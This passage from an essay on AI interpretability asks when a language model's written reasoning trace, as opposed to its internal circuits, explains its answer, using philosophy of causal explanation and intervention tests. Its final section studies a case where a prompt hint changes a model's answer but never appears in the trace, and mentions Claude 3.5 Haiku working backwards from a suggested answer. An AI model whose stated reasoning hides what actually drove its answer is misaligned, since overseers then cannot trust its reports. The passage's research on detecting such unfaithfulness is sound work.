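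Woodward argues that human limits affect which explanations we can produce, but not whether the details we leave out matter. So even if we favour the trace because it is easier to use, the choice does not depend only on our limits. Nobody can follow billions of activations, which is a good reason to want a short explanation. But if the model's answer depends on a quirk of wording, an explanation that omits the quirk is incomplete.

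How detailed an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. Robertson notes that "smoking causes cancer" is detailed enough for public health policy, while a doctor planning one patient's care may also need to consider the patient's genes. Similarly, a company deciding whether to use a model might be satisfied to know that its traces usually explain its answers, but someone investigating one harmful answer would want to know whether that answer was an exception.

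Our purposes also determine which fact we want to explain. In Robertson's example, evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires quantum mechanics. Neither explanation replaces the other. For a language model, the written step might explain why it answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but only the circuit explains how it retrieved "Texas" from the text.

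Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that researchers often choose a level of description arbitrarily, for instance because earlier work used it. They recommend explaining a system at several levels: what it does and why, the steps it takes, and the components that carry out those steps. Findings at each level can guide the search at the others. In one case they describe, researchers located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information but could not reliably edit the facts by changing those layers. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have misunderstood what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the steps leading to the output.

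Sometimes a single explanation needs variables from more than one level. Woodward thinks that facts about the brain probably still matter to much human behaviour even once we know the relevant psychological facts. Where they do, an explanation that combines the two is better than a purely psychological one. The same should hold for a model whose answer depends on both the steps written in its trace and an internal state missing from the trace. We should add that state to the explanation, but we don't have to replace the written steps with a circuit or include every other activation.

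### A step the answer depends on

When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane gave Qwen3-4B lookup problems, its answer usually depended on the name in each written step, which favours the trace in this case. Suppose that, for a particular problem, neither rephrasing "The r of X is Y" as "Y is the r of X" nor patching in activations from the rephrased run changes the answer. The name in the step then explains why the model gave this answer rather than the one a different name would have produced.

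The circuit that reads the name comes later in the same causal chain. Knowing the circuit would help us predict, for example, what would happen if researchers disabled an attention head, but someone asking about the effect of the name doesn't need it. If one phrasing did make the model misread the step, we would have to mention the phrasing too, and the circuit might show why it caused the misreading.

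### A step the model bypasses

In the imagined Dallas run, the model could write "Dallas is in Texas" and then derive "Texas" again from the prompt when it answers. Researchers could test this by replacing the sentence with one of similar length that names no state, such as "Dallas is a large city", rather than with a false statement about Dallas, which the model might correct. They could also block the internal route by suppressing the Texas features that come directly from "Dallas". The table shows whether the model should still answer "Austin" in each case.

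| Intervention | It needs the written step | It needs the internal route | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the state from the text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Block the internal route | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do both | No | No | No |

If the model's answer depends only on the internal circuit, changing the content of the written step doesn't change the answer. The circuit is then the correct causal explanation, and the written step fails the most basic requirement for one, even if it describes the reasoning correctly.

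If either route alone can produce the answer, removing one doesn't change it, and an explanation should mention both. But the internal route might be only a backup that takes over when the written state is missing. To check this, researchers could remove the written state while keeping the internal route at its values from the original run. If the model no longer answers "Austin", the original answer depended on the written state.

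### A hint the trace doesn't mention

In the last case, the professor's hint changes an answer from B to C but never appears in the trace. Researchers can remove the hint from the prompt and keep the trace the same to test whether the hint affects the answer without going through the trace, as in Zaman and Srivastava's measure of direct effects.

If the answer remains C, the hint makes no further difference once we fix the trace. This resembles conditional irrelevance, except that the hint is an earlier cause of the trace rather than a finer description of it. Robertson likewise compares a nearby cause that screens off a more distant one to a higher-level fact that screens off its details. Whether we can leave out the hint still depends on which what-if question we ask, because only the hint explains why the model argued for C.

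If removing the hint changes the answer even when the trace stays the same, the trace doesn't carry all of the hint's influence. If changing the trace also changes the answer, an explanation should cite both the hint and the trace. We need the circuit only to explain how the hint affected the answer other than through the trace.

In either case, the cause missing from the trace is a sentence in the prompt. An attribution graph might lead researchers to that sentence, as one did when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a suggested answer. But someone who already suspects the hint can test it more simply by running the model without it.
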